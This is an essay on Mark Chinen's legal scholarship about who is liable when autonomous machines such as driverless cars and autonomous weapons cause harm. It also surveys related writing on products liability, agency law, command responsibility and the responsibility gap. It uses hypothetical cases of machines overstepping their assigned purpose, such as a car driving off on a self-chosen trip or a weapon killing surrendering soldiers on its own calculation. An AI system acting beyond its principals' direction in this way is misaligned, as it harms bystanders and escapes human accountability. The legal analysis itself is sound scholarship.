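# Mark Chinen on Individual Liability for Harms Caused by Autonomous Machines

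## The question Chinen set out to answer

Mark Chinen is an American law professor who writes about legal responsibility for the harm that autonomous machines cause. In this field, an autonomous machine is a machine or software system that selects its own actions to some degree. A car that drives with nobody at the wheel has much more autonomy than one that only brakes by itself. Chinen asks which people are legally responsible when such a machine injures someone. In *The Co-Evolution of Autonomous Machines and Legal Responsibility*, Chinen (2016) argued that existing law works fairly well as long as lawyers can connect the machine's acts to human beings, but less well as that connection weakens. A 2019 book, *Law and Autonomous Machines*, grew out of the article.

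Chinen began writing about autonomous machines late in his career. He earned a divinity degree at Yale and a law degree at Harvard and then, according to Seattle University School of Law's *Panelist Biographies*, practised trade, banking, corporate and securities law at the Washington firm Covington & Burling. He moved to Seattle University in 1996, according to his curriculum vitae. Most of what he published over the next twenty years concerns international law, including customary law among states, the peace clause of Japan's constitution and compensation for seized investments.

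One of those earlier pieces already contains the problem he later found in machines. Chinen (2014), in *Complexity Theory and the Horizontal and Vertical Dimensions of State Responsibility*, asked why citizens should bear the cost when their state breaks international law. A state that owes compensation gets the money by taxing its people more or spending less on them, so people who did nothing wrong end up paying. His example was Paraguay. In 2010 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that the country had failed to give members of an indigenous community access to water, food, health care and education, and held it responsible for thirteen deaths. During the same proceedings, Paraguay was defending a foreign investor's claim, which it lost in 2012 at a cost of $39 million plus interest. Chinen suggested that the two sets of obligations can conflict, though not that every dollar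 paid to an investor is taken from public services such as health care.

He explained the difficulty with complexity theory, the study of systems whose overall behaviour nobody can predict from the behaviour of their parts. If a state is such a system, its actions can't be traced directly to those of its citizens, and any rule that makes citizens bear the state's liability will be partly arbitrary. The 2016 article has the same structure, with a machine in place of the state. Chinen calls the general problem associational responsibility, which means making someone answer for a harm because of their link to whoever or whatever caused it. He notes that a person and an autonomous machine working together, as a "group" of two, raise the same questions that philosophers ask about groups.

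### One accident and the law that might apply

Suppose an owner sends a self-driving car to fetch a friend from the station. On the way back, with the friend in the rear seat, the car fails to slow for a pedestrian on a crossing and breaks the pedestrian's leg. The designer of the driving software, the manufacturer that sold the car, the owner who sent it out, and the passenger might each be held liable. The car itself cannot pay damages or go to prison. Who is liable depends on which body of law the pedestrian's lawyer, or a prosecutor, relies on.

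To recover for negligence, the pedestrian would have to show that a particular defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused the injury. For example, the designer might never have tested the software at dusk, or the owner might have ignored a warning about a dirty camera. The pedestrian would have almost no case against the passenger, who was riding in the back seat and had no task to neglect.

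Under strict liability, a claimant must show a relevant connection between the defendant and the harm, but need not show fault. Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, uses the standard example of a tiger. Everyone expects a loose tiger to hurt people, so the keeper pays for whatever it does, however good the cage was. Chinen refers to the nineteenth-century English case of *Rylands v Fletcher*, in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. If legislators applied strict liability to self-driving cars, they would have to choose whose connection counts, and the maker and the owner are the obvious candidates. Chinen also mentions the economic argument that under strict liability a manufacturer will pass its costs on in the price, and some buyers will then switch to a cheaper and less dangerous product.

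Products liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. The defect may be in how one item was made (a badly fitted camera), in the design of the whole line (software that misreads dark clothing), or in the warnings (a manual that does not mention heavy rain). Courts have more than one test for a defective design. Much also depends on what the manufacturer should have foreseen, and Asaro lists the usual ways of showing this: the manufacturer knew of the problem, a reasonable person would have foreseen it, or standard industry practice would have revealed it.

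Under agency law, one party (the principal) can be liable for the acts of another (the agent). An employer pays if a delivery driver hits a parked car while making deliveries, but the driver pays if it happens while taking the truck to visit a friend, because that trip isn't part of the employer's business. Lawyers call such a departure a frolic and detour. Chinen observes that a self-driving car is not so different from a human chauffeur. On that view, the owner is the principal and the trip to the station is the principal's business, so the owner pays for the broken leg even if the owner wasn't careless.

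Criminal liability is the hardest to establish. Most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind, such as an intention to injure or knowledge that injury will follow. For some offences, a serious enough lapse of care is sufficient. Asaro thinks prosecutors could convict an artificial system's operators by proving intent, or a foreseeable risk serious enough to count as criminal negligence. Nobody in the car example comes close to meeting either standard. Military law adds command responsibility, under which a superior is criminally liable for crimes by subordinates that the superior failed to prevent or punish. Chinen considers whether courts could extend it to autonomous weapons.

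These bodies of law assign liability on two different grounds. Liability in negligence and most criminal law depends on what the defendant personally did or had in mind. Strict liability and agency law allow a court to hold someone liable because of a connection. Chinen claims that lawyers and judges accept the first ground readily and the second with some unease, which most moral philosophers share.

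### Asaro's call and Balkin's tools

The 2016 article opens with a challenge from Peter Asaro, a scholar of technology and ethics at the New School in New York. In a 2014 essay, Asaro called for theories of punishment, agency and responsibility that fit "systems of humans and machines working together", so that large organisations of both would produce good results and people could hold them to account and reform them when they did not. Chinen noticed that Asaro took the arrival of autonomous machines for granted and wanted theories that would make it turn out well. He also noticed that Asaro was concerned more with large organisations than with individuals, and wrote of people and machines working together rather than people using machines, which suggests that the machine has become something like a colleague.

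The car shows why the second observation matters. One firm may supply the cameras, another the maps and a third the driving software, and hundreds of engineers may have worked on the parts. Lawyers have rules for large enterprises, but in Chinen's view they apply them by treating each enterprise as one person. For example, they treat a manufacturer as a single defendant in a products case and a state as a single wrongdoer in international law. This is convenient when the pedestrian only wants compensation from a solvent company, but less useful for finding out which engineers, managers or suppliers should have acted differently.

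In his later paper, Asaro explains more exactly what is new. One difficulty is unpredictability. Engineers can test a fixed program before they sell it, but a system that keeps learning after the sale depends on data its designers never saw. The other difficulty is that the machine acts but is not a legal person. If a car misjudges a crossing by itself, there may be no user to sue, as there would be if someone misused a hammer. Asaro compares the situation with that of parents, who may have to answer for what their small children do but usually not for their adult children. Unlike an adult child, however, the car cannot be sued, so the comparison fails on the crucial point.

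Chinen drew on the work of the legal scholar Jack Balkin to explain how societies respond to such problems. In *Cultural Software*, Balkin (1998) treats culture as a stock of tools that people use to make more tools. These include technologies such as computers, institutions such as banks, and know-how such as fluency in a language. As Chinen summarises the theory, people meet a new situation with the tools they already have, and any tool has several uses, some of which its makers never foresaw. Using the tools creates new circumstances, and people then have to modify the tools to cope with them.

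Legal doctrines are tools of this kind. In an invented example, courts use products liability to make manufacturers pay for every injury at a crossing. Manufacturers might program their cars to stop whenever a pedestrian comes near the kerb, and install recorders to prove that the cars had stopped. Drivers behind would then run into cars that had stopped for no visible reason, litigants would fight over the recordings, and judges would have to adjust a body of law that developed around much simpler goods. Chinen has this sort of loop in mind. He argues that designers and policymakers already take existing liability rules into account, and that in this sense the rules are guiding what gets built. He therefore resists the common complaint that technology is running ahead of the law.

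I would not lean too hard on Balkin's scheme, since almost any legal change would fit it.

 It does not tell anyone which doctrine will give way, or when. For that, Chinen relies on two variables of his own.

### The link to people and the machine's autonomy

Chinen's first parameter is the nexus between the machine and human activity, meaning how closely lawyers can associate what the machine did with particular people. The second is how far the machine makes its own decisions. Three versions of the car show how the two interact.

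In the simplest version, the owner drives, and the car keeps its lane and can brake in an emergency. If the owner is looking at a phone when the pedestrian steps out, this is an ordinary case of negligent driving, perhaps with a products liability claim if the emergency brake should have worked. The car is close to a plain tool, like the pruning shears in Chinen's example. When a man damages his neighbour's bushes with them, it is clear that he did it.

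If the car instead steers, brakes and changes lanes while the owner watches the road, ready to take over, then the car makes the decision that injures the pedestrian, but the owner could have overridden it. The owner's link to the injury is less direct, since the complaint is now about poor supervision, and a court would have to decide whether an attentive person could have noticed the mistake in time. Chinen warns that the law's incentive to take care weakens as people become less able to supervise. Cars of this kind were already on the road when he wrote. The May 2016 death that he cites as the first in a self-driving vehicle involved Tesla's Autopilot, which required the driver to stay alert.

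In the driverless version, nobody is watching, because the owner is at home and the friend is reading in the back. Neither has been careless, and the designer may have had no way to foresee this particular error. Even so, Chinen does not think that high autonomy alone prevents the law from assigning liability. If people designed a machine for a purpose and are using it for that purpose, he finds it relatively straightforward to distribute liability among them, even when the machine is fully autonomous. Here, the car was on an errand for the owner and was doing the job the manufacturer sold it to do.

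Responsibility is harder to assign when the car is no longer on the owner's errand. Suppose the car delivers the friend and then, for reasons it learned on the road and nobody gave it, crosses the city instead of going home and hits the pedestrian there. This is the machine's version of a frolic and detour. The owner can say the car was not on the owner's business, and the designer can say nobody could have expected the trip. Chinen notes that a court might still hold the manufacturer responsible for selling a car capable of this, but that argument is more strained. By contrast, an owner who ordered the car to run someone down would be guilty however autonomous it was, and Chinen makes the same point about an officer who instructs a machine to commit a war crime.

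The two parameters are not fully independent, because autonomy undermines liability by weakening the link, some parts of it more than others. A driverless car takes control away from the owner while still serving the owner's purposes. Negligence and criminal law depend heavily on control and foresight, so they become harder to apply early on, as machines gain autonomy. Agency law depends more on whose business the machine was doing, so it can still apply until the machine pursues its own purposes. In 2016, Chinen found it difficult to imagine a machine that truly acted on its own.

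Chinen's larger thesis is that law and machines will change each other, which the title calls "co-evolution". As the link between individuals and the harms machines cause weakens, lawmakers must either accept more responsibility by association or let manufacturers, owners and users escape legal responsibility, leaving what other writers call a responsibility gap. Chinen expected this pressure to make people more tolerant of responsibility by association and more reliant on insurance. It would also encourage proposals to give machines legal personhood, which corporations already have and which would let machines hold rights and owe duties.

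Engineers would meanwhile change the machines. They can program a car to obey traffic law, but only up to a point, because nobody can reduce all law to rules of decision and many legal questions arise only after the event. For the most autonomous machines, Chinen expected designers to aim for something closer to a disposition to behave well. Success would strengthen the case for giving machines legal and moral rights, and lawmakers would have to think again. He presented this as a possible trajectory and gave no dates. He assumed no upper limit on machines' sophistication because he thought governments were unlikely to impose one in the near term.

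## How existing law reaches designers, makers, owners and users: the 2016 article

Chinen sorts existing law by the kind of machine involved. Legal writers mostly apply products liability to self-driving cars, agency law to programs that make contracts, and command responsibility to autonomous weapons. He treats ordinary negligence and domestic criminal law only in passing. This omission matters for the pedestrian with the broken leg because people injured in car crashes usually plead both negligence and strict liability, as Marchant and Lindor (2012) point out in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*. Chinen later gave existing law and individual responsibility a chapter each in *Law and Autonomous Machines* (2019).

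### From the driver to the manufacturer

In an ordinary crash, the driver is nearly always at fault. Marchant and Lindor cite a federal study of 5,471 crashes in which investigators named the driver as the primary cause in 5,096, the vehicle in 130, and the road or the weather in 135. Driverless cars should crash far less often, but when they do, something will usually have gone wrong with the car's own system. The manufacturer then pays for a larger share of a smaller number of accidents.

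The pedestrian's lawyer also has practical reasons to sue the manufacturer. It has money and is responsible for the finished car, whereas the firm that supplied the camera is liable only if the camera was defective when it left the factory. Marchant and Lindor expect courts to treat the software engineer in much the same way. They add that programming counts as a service, so a court would judge the engineer's work under negligence or malpractice rules.

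The person in the car can still be at fault. An owner might switch on the automatic mode in heavy rain although the manual says not to, or fail to use an override in time. In a 1949 case about a collision between two planes, one of them on autopilot, the judge blamed the pilot rather than the autopilot's design, because whoever is in charge of such a plane has to keep a lookout. The same reasoning would apply to an owner who is supposed to be watching the road, but it would not help the pedestrian make a claim against an owner who is at home while the car drives itself.

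Marchant and Lindor worried that manufacturers facing this shift would hold back cars that are safer overall. Eight years later, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), Marchant and Bazzi still thought the manufacturers were right to be concerned.

### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect, such as the badly fitted camera, is a departure from the intended design. Liability for it is fully strict, so the maker is liable even if it took all possible care. Marchant and Lindor expect few such cases because manufacturers can produce software and navigation systems with low error rates.

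Marchant and Lindor think a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by disclosing the ways it knows the system can fail. It might also ask buyers to sign a waiver accepting the risk. Courts often refuse to enforce such waivers, though, and even a valid one would bind only the owner and perhaps the passengers, not pedestrians.

Most of the argument is therefore about design, which American courts judge by two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. This test helps the pedestrian, since anyone who buys a self-driving car expects it to stop for a person on a crossing. According to Marchant and Lindor, however, the test is losing favour in many states, and lawyers consider it poorly suited to cases that depend on technical evidence.

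The alternative, the reasonable-alternative-design test, comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American case law that courts often follow but do not have to. The pedestrian must show that a different design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the car was not reasonably safe without that change. An expert witness might propose a second sensor that works in poor light, or software that slows the car before every crossing. The manufacturer might reply that the sensor costs too much, or that slowing at every crossing causes rear-end collisions.

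This is close to an argument about negligence. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2019) calls "strict" a misnomer for modern products liability, because most states' tests depend on what was reasonable and foreseeable. Marchant and Lindor also treat negligence and strict liability together, except for manufacturing defects. The overlap strengthens Chinen's thesis. In a design case, the jury still judges people's decisions by what they could have foreseen, so as people lose control of their machines, the claim gets weaker for much the same reason as a negligence claim does. This happens even though products liability looks like the doctrine best able to cope with that loss of control, because it doesn't require the claimant to find a careless engineer.

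### Can the pedestrian prove the defect?

*Robots as Products* (2013), by Bertolini, is the most confident defence of current law that Chinen cites. It separates strong autonomy, meaning self-awareness and free will, from weak autonomy, meaning that a machine can operate without constant human control. Bertolini argues that strong autonomy would force lawmakers to change the liability rules, but that weak autonomy is no reason to change them. The ability to learn is no reason either, because a learning machine is still running a program or using a freedom that its producer gave it. Robots are therefore products, and judges can adapt the existing rules to them through foreseeability and the development risk defence. That defence excuses a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on sale.

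Bertolini claims only that autonomous machines fit the existing categories, and concedes that product liability rules are often ineffective and that lawmakers may have policy reasons to change them for particular machines. An injured person can still lose under rules that fit. If the car's error was undiscoverable, for example, the development risk defence leaves the pedestrian to bear the cost.

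Others whom Chinen cites doubt that claimants will be able to prove their case. In a 2012 chapter, Asaro agreed that products liability would cover many of the legal issues, but feared that courts would struggle to tell whether a manufacturer had designed its machine with proper care. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in their 2011 book on a legal theory of artificial agents, were more pessimistic. They thought claimants had the best chance when a system built into a physical object causes catastrophic damage, which describes a car accident better than harm done by software alone. In other cases, they expected claimants to have trouble showing a defect, partly because it is hard to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

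Chopra and White also noted that users must configure some machines themselves. If the owner had chosen a setting that lets the car approach crossings faster, the manufacturer would argue that this choice broke the chain of causation between its design and the broken leg. The pedestrian could answer that a safe car would not offer the setting, but would have to prove that too. Casey accepts that poor maintenance or later modification could free the manufacturer from liability, though he regards these as edge cases.

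Marchant and Lindor predict almost the opposite result from the same design test. After an accident everyone knows what went wrong, and the claimant's expert can nearly always name an adjustment that would have prevented it. The adjustment looks cheap compared with a death or a serious injury. Proving that its cars are safer than human drivers does not help the manufacturer much, because the jury is comparing the car with a slightly better version of the same car. General Motors tried a similar argument in the 1990s, when people sued over pickup trucks with fuel tanks outside the frame. It said the trucks were safer overall than most vehicles on the road, but juries were largely unmoved.

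Marchant and Lindor make an exception for errors that nobody could easily have foreseen or fixed and that came with the move to a safer technology. They think the manufacturer has a much stronger defence in these cases. Asaro worries about the same sort of error, so the two sides disagree mainly about how common it will be.

Casey answers the doubters differently, arguing that a claimant doesn't need to find the faulty line of code. Under an old rule of negligence called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer fault from the circumstances of an accident. His main example is a series of claims that Toyota cars had accelerated on their own because of a software error. The claimants never located the exact error, but in 2013 a federal court in California refused to throw out one of the claims before trial, because a jury could reasonably believe, from the driver's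 testimony and the expert evidence, that the car had kept accelerating while she was braking. An Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in another case that year, and Toyota then moved to settle more than 400 others. Casey adds that courts treat software built into a car as part of the car, so a manufacturer can't avoid products liability by calling the code a service.

The pedestrian would have better evidence than the Toyota drivers did, because self-driving cars record what their sensors detect and how the car responds. If the log shows a clear view of the crossing and no braking, a jury hardly needs to examine the software. Casey also looked at the accidents reported in California between January 2014 and September 2018. An automated system was in control of the car in 86 of them, and none of those led to a significant dispute over fault or went to trial.

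Those figures are less reassuring than Casey suggests. The automated system was at fault in only two of the 86 accidents. It is easy to prove that a human driver ran into the back of a robot car waiting at a light, but such cases are little evidence of how easily someone can prove a defect when the robot car is to blame.

Still, Casey seems right about the accident at the crossing. A jury can infer a defect when a sound car would not have had the accident, and sound cars stop for people on crossings. The inference is weaker if the car met a confusing scene and did what a careful driver might have done, or if the owner had changed the settings. Even when the inference holds, it identifies only the company and not the engineer or supplier who made the mistake, whom Chinen thought the law already had trouble identifying.

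### The car as a chauffeur

If the owner is liable as the car's principal, the pedestrian may not have to argue about design. But under the rule in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, employers are liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. A court would therefore first have to find that the car itself had committed a tort.

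In December 2017 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began to change lanes in San Francisco at twelve miles per hour. When a minivan ahead slowed down, the car returned to its original lane and struck Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson, but he sued General Motors. His complaint accused the car, rather than the person in the driver's seat, of driving negligently. Casey believes this was probably the first such accusation in an American court filing. The parties settled quickly, so no judge decided whether a car can be negligent.

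A larger obstacle is that an agent must be a "person". The Restatement (Third) of Agency defines a person as an individual, an organisation with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations, a government body, or any other entity with that capacity. A car has no such capacity, and Chinen points out that the law would have to grant it before a car could be an agent under this definition. That is a large legal change to make so that a pedestrian can collect from a car owner. Chopra and White would accept at least part of it, since they argue for giving machines some form of legal agency. A court could also apply the employer's rule by analogy without calling the car an agent. If the court refused, the car would be only the owner's instrument, and the owner would be liable only for personal carelessness, such as ignoring the warning about the dirty camera.

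The chauffeur analogy also changes what a victim can do after a frolic. The victim can still sue a human chauffeur, but a car can't pay, so the victim has to go back to the manufacturer and prove a design defect. For a car this may be easier than it sounds, because an expert could point to software that refuses any trip nobody has requested. It would be harder for a machine that people buy because it finds its own tasks.

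In AI and Faith's interview *On Autonomous Vehicles, AI Bias, and Law*, Chinen explained the owner's position more simply. As long as a company arguably controls its AI system, the company is responsible for what the system does. If the owner no longer controls the system, lawyers may start to compare it to a wild animal and hold the owner strictly liable just for owning it. Bertolini finds the comparison with animals misleading.

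Agency law works better for online shops. The owner of a shopping site knows the rules its program applies but has no particular contract in mind when a customer clicks "buy". Chopra and White would rely on apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a principal must honour a deal if something the principal did led the customer to reasonably believe that the agent had authority to make it. The shop leads customers to believe this by running the site. A customer who sees an absurdly low price caused by a computer error cannot reasonably believe the deal is authorised, and so bears the loss. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo largely agrees, but thinks agency law would work less well if an automated trading system caused enormous losses.

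### Crimes, commanders and states

Chinen takes his main examples of criminal liability from war. The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to use no more force than a military objective calls for. Suppose an officer sends an autonomous weapon to destroy a column of tanks, and the weapon mistakes a bus for a tank and fires on it. The officer never intended to attack civilians and may have had no reason to expect that the weapon would. Several of the commentators Chinen cites doubt that either the officer in the field or the commanding officer would have the mens rea for a war crime.

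Part of the doctrine of command responsibility, under which a commander can be guilty without having ordered a crime, could apply to autonomous weapons. A commander who has seen a weapon misidentify vehicles can ground it, and should be held responsible for failing to do so. But the doctrine requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and a weapon can't commit one because it has no guilty mind. The commander's duty to punish the subordinate also makes no sense for a machine.

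In *Friend of Humans*, Toscano (2015) argues that existing law is enough to deal with autonomous weapons. The philosopher Robert Sparrow believes that nobody could justly be held responsible for what these weapons do. Toscano replies that an autonomous weapon is still a weapon, and the commander who ordered it into action remains ultimately responsible for it. If people made mistakes in designing, building or using it, courts can apply the same theories of civil and criminal liability as they do for other weapons. Chinen also notes Toscano's point that these weapons constantly record data, which would help investigators and could make command responsibility more effective than it is now.

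Toscano also relies on a safeguard proposed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Before a mission, software would show the operator and commander their ethical responsibilities, which they would have to accept explicitly. If the weapon encountered a situation that conflicted with its constraints, it would stop and request instructions, and a human who overrode the constraint would take responsibility for doing so.

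Such a system would let a prosecutor know exactly who made the decision. But in the bus case, the weapon had a high confidence level in a wrong decision, so it did not refer that decision to a human. Calling the commander "ultimately responsible" does not establish the missing mens rea. Toscano's argument is convincing for weapons that people closely supervise, which he expected in the near term, and for commanders who knew that a weapon was unreliable. It does not cover a careful commander whose weapon makes an error that testing had not revealed.

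If no officer is guilty, the state may still be liable under international law because it deployed the weapon as part of a state function. However, nobody goes to prison, and citizens bear the cost, as in Chinen's earlier work on states.

Chinen also mentions three doctrines that prosecutors use when a crime involves several people. Conspiracy punishes people for agreeing to commit a crime. Aiding and abetting covers those who knowingly help someone else commit one. Joint criminal enterprise holds people who share a criminal plan liable for crimes that others commit in carrying it out. All three depend on a guilty human purpose, so none would apply to engineers who built the car in good faith. Chinen adds that conspiracy and joint criminal enterprise are controversial because they focus too little on individual culpability.

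Chinen says almost nothing about whether the programmer of a car that kills a pedestrian could be guilty of manslaughter. Marta Bo (2024) addresses that question under national criminal law in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, which also covers the criminal responsibility of people who program autonomous weapons.

Arranged by person, the possible claims and their weak points are as follows.

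| Person | What a claimant or prosecutor can use | Where the case may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Negligence or malpractice for careless programming; products liability for a component that was already defective when supplied; criminal law if the designer meant to help a crime | Nobody could foresee the error; hundreds of engineers worked on the system; the designer had no guilty purpose |
| Manufacturer | Products liability for manufacturing, design and warning defects; a design claim if the machine leaves its errand | The claimant can't show a reasonable alternative design; the error was unforeseeable; the user's settings broke the chain of causation |
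| Owner or operator, including a military commander or a state | Agency law for harm done on the owner's errand; negligence for poor upkeep; command responsibility; state responsibility | The machine is not a "person" and so cannot be an agent; it was on a frolic; the commander lacked mens rea; the state pays but nobody is punished |
| User, including a soldier who directs a weapon | Negligence for ignoring instructions or failing to take over; criminal law for ordering the machine to commit a crime | A passenger has no task to neglect; a supervisor had no time to react; a soldier gave a lawful order and the machine chose the wrong target |

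## Why Chinen expects a responsibility gap to remain

All of the pedestrian's possible claims can fail, and Chinen thinks they tend to fail for the same reason. When nobody was careless, a judge can make someone pay only by holding that person responsible for what the car did, and Chinen finds no fully satisfactory account of when that is fair.

### How the gap opens

Chinen's argument starts with ethics. Aristotle thought people deserve blame for what they do voluntarily, and that someone who acts out of ignorance is not acting voluntarily. The twentieth-century philosopher Peter Strawson started from the resentment people feel when others treat them badly, which they may give up if the other person has an excuse. Gary Watson, a later philosopher, thought it unfair to impose sanctions on people who had no reasonable opportunity to avoid them. Chinen points out that these accounts, though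 they differ in many ways, all assume an individual who knew what might happen and was free to act differently.

Chinen thinks this picture is largely why lawyers treat even a company or a state as one individual. An owner or designer who had little control over a machine doesn't fit the picture well. A court can still make them pay through associational responsibility, but Chinen compares that to holding people responsible for what their relatives did, which most of us avoid doing.

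The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which argues that people are responsible for a machine only if they control it. Normally, a manufacturer hands control to the buyer by explaining what the machine will do. If someone burns their house down with a candle, it is their own fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. A manufacturer cannot explain what a machine will do if it keeps learning after the sale.

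Matthias's main example is a vehicle exploring Mars. It finds its own way using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and estimates of how hard each stretch was. It then falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was sound, the code was correct, and the vehicle relied on what it learned on Mars. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors, so its designers cannot eliminate them all. Society must either do without such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly take the blame for some of the harm they do.

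A lost Mars vehicle injures no one, but Matthias also imagined an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that learns that galloping saves its battery. It gallops around the apartment and runs into a small child. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose one of them bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does this without malfunctioning, having calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers may not be to blame, since they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and they can't predict every choice of a machine that learns. A commander who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, but this weapon picked its own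 target. Sparrow thinks it becomes less fair to blame the commander as weapons become more autonomous. He also thinks punishing the weapon would be pointless unless it could suffer.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear the blame themselves. He believes that in a just war someone must be answerable for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He does not apply this conclusion to the weapons of 2007, which he considers still comparable to other long-range weapons.

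Chinen does not apply Sparrow's conclusion to law. People may generally do whatever the law does not forbid, so building and using an autonomous machine may be legal even if no court can hold anyone liable for what it does. This makes the problem worse, because the machines can go on causing harm for which nobody is accountable. Chinen also thinks the problem could arise well before machines are as autonomous as those Sparrow imagined.

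### The incentives on each side

If nobody is liable, the injured bear their own losses. Designers and manufacturers lose a reason to avoid unreasonable risks, and armed forces have less reason to build and use weapons that comply with the law of war. Chinen finds this especially worrying because one reason for developing autonomous machines is that they might eventually be safer than people.

Chinen argues that if people are liable whatever they do, they have little reason to be careful or to stop others from doing harm, since they will have to pay for the others' acts anyway. He cites Mark Reiff, who points out in his work on collective punishment that if a group's members know they will suffer for each other's crimes, they might as well join in and share the proceeds.

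Chinen's point fits a car manufacturer poorly, because a company that pays for every injury its cars cause still saves money each time it prevents one. The point is more convincing for people who cannot affect the outcome, such as an owner who stayed at home or an engineer whose component worked perfectly. It is a reason to be careful about whom to make strictly liable, but a weak argument against strict liability itself.

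### Shared goals and shared benefits

Philosophers have looked for fair grounds for passing responsibility from a group to its members, and Chinen tests whether two of these grounds apply to autonomous machines.

One possible reason to hold the manufacturer, the software developer and the engineers all responsible for what the car does is that they shared the goal of putting it on the road. Ian Lee, a legal scholar, makes a version of this argument about teams, whose members he says answer for each other because each contributes to the team's goal. Chinen objects that this makes sense for conspirators, whose goal is a crime, but that there is nothing wrong with building a car. People with the same goal may also disagree about how to reach it. For example, if one soldier commits a war crime, the others on the mission are not guilty of it. Chinen also doubts that a contract to supply parts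 is enough to make two companies a team.

If the companies are liable because they could foresee that someone would get hurt, then their shared goal is not what makes them liable. Chinen adds in a footnote that so many things are foreseeable that calling a risk foreseeable is really a way of deciding who should bear it.

The other ground is shared benefit, the principle that people who gain from an activity should help pay for the damage. This would include the owner, who got a friend home from the station, and the companies that made money from the car. But the benefits are unequal, sometimes impossible to measure, and may be far smaller than the bill, as when an owner who saved a taxi fare has to pay for a broken leg. Reiff also objects that receiving a benefit is a different wrong from causing the harm.

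The political theorist Avia Pasternak thinks it is wrong to punish the members of a group for what the group did, because punishment condemns them personally, but acceptable to make them share the cost of compensation. This distinction seems to weaken Chinen's argument. Chinen replies that someone who pays without having done anything wrong is still liable by association. That is true, but people often tolerate such liability. Employers pay for their drivers' mistakes, for example, and few people think this makes the employer a wrongdoer. The discomfort Chinen describes is much stronger when someone might go to prison.

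### Proposals for closing the gap

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, would make the manufacturer of a self-driving car strictly liable. According to Chinen, Vladeck concedes that this can be unfair to the manufacturer, so he would let it recover part of the money from suppliers and programmers as members of a common enterprise. Nobody would have to work out whose part failed, which may be impossible, but a firm that supplied a flawless camera might have to contribute. Chinen calls this controversial because it extends liability by association even further.

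In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue gives a reason for making a company pay that does not depend on blame. Logue asks what sort of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure against it. A company that offers financial advice by AI should not have to cover its clients' market losses, because it can't control the market and nobody can insure against a general fall. A car manufacturer can improve the software and buy insurance, so Logue's reasoning answers much of Chinen's objection to making the manufacturer pay. It does less to justify making an individual programmer pay, since the programmer may be unable to do either.

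Another proposal, aimed at individuals, comes from a working group of scholars. In 2010 they drew up five rules on moral responsibility for computer systems, which Keith Miller published the following year. Under Rule 2, a person's responsibility does not shrink because more people join the project, and it covers any effects that person could reasonably foresee, including those after the system is in use. An engineer who knows that the software misreads dark clothing can't excuse keeping quiet by pointing to several hundred colleagues. However, Chinen quotes Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote a book on teaching robots right from wrong, as saying that with so many teams working on separate modules, possibly nobody understands how the whole system will react to a new situation. Rule 2 therefore covers known weaknesses but not the unexpected behavior that worried Matthias.

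No-fault insurance would pay the pedestrian without anyone having to explain the accident, and would spread the cost over many people. Chinen objects that an injury does not by itself show why people who had nothing to do with it should pay, or how much each should contribute. Pasternak thinks it is fairest to divide the cost in proportion, but that this is sometimes hard to do. Dividing it at random is easy but unfair, so she prefers equal shares. Chinen regards equal shares as a compromise that still needs a justification. Insurance can also encourage people to take more risks.

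Chinen also worries that money alone may not be enough for victims. He cites a survey by Jason Thompson and colleagues of 934 road-trauma survivors covered by the same no-fault scheme. Those who thought themselves less responsible for the accident had worse mental and physical health afterwards, and this made far more difference than the other factors in the study. (Chinen's footnote misstates the comparison, by mistake contrasting people who blame others with people who blame others.) *Does Blame Impede Health Recovery After Transport Accidents?* found a similar pattern among 2,940 people. Those who blamed the other person had spent less time in hospital than those who blamed themselves, but used more health-care services, an average of 13.6 compared with 9.0.

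Someone hit by a driverless car on a crossing will probably blame somebody else, which puts them in the group that recovers less well. But neither result shows that victims get better when the person they blame has to pay, and Chinen admits that this is unclear. In the second study, people with whiplash were also especially likely to blame the other person, so the type of injury may explain part of the difference. Chinen's footnote also cites research, some of it on lawsuits, in which people with access to compensation recovered worse than people without it. This evidence is a poor reason to prefer litigation to insurance.

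The most radical proposal comes from F. Allan Hanson, who argued in 2009 that a person and a machine can form a single "extended agency". A person can do things with a car that they can't do with a bicycle, and so has greater responsibilities when driving. Hanson says that when an act requires both a human and a machine, the two together perform it and are responsible for it. Chinen thinks people who depend heavily on machines might come to see themselves this way, and might then find it less unfair to answer for harm they did not intend. But only the human will feel the consequences. People also join and leave such pairs throughout the day, as when they get into a car or sit down at a computer. Even if the friend in the back seat forms an extended agency with the car for twenty minutes, it is hard to say why the friend should share responsibility for the broken leg.

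### Change at the margins

Chinen concludes that the human individual is so central to how people think about ethics and law that any change will happen only "at the margins". If so, he writes, Sparrow and others are right that there is a responsibility gap, and it is likely to persist. This is a prediction about what people will accept. His objections show that each proposal holds some people responsible by association, but they don't show that voters or judges will reject this. Voters and judges have long accepted it in strict liability and employers' liability.

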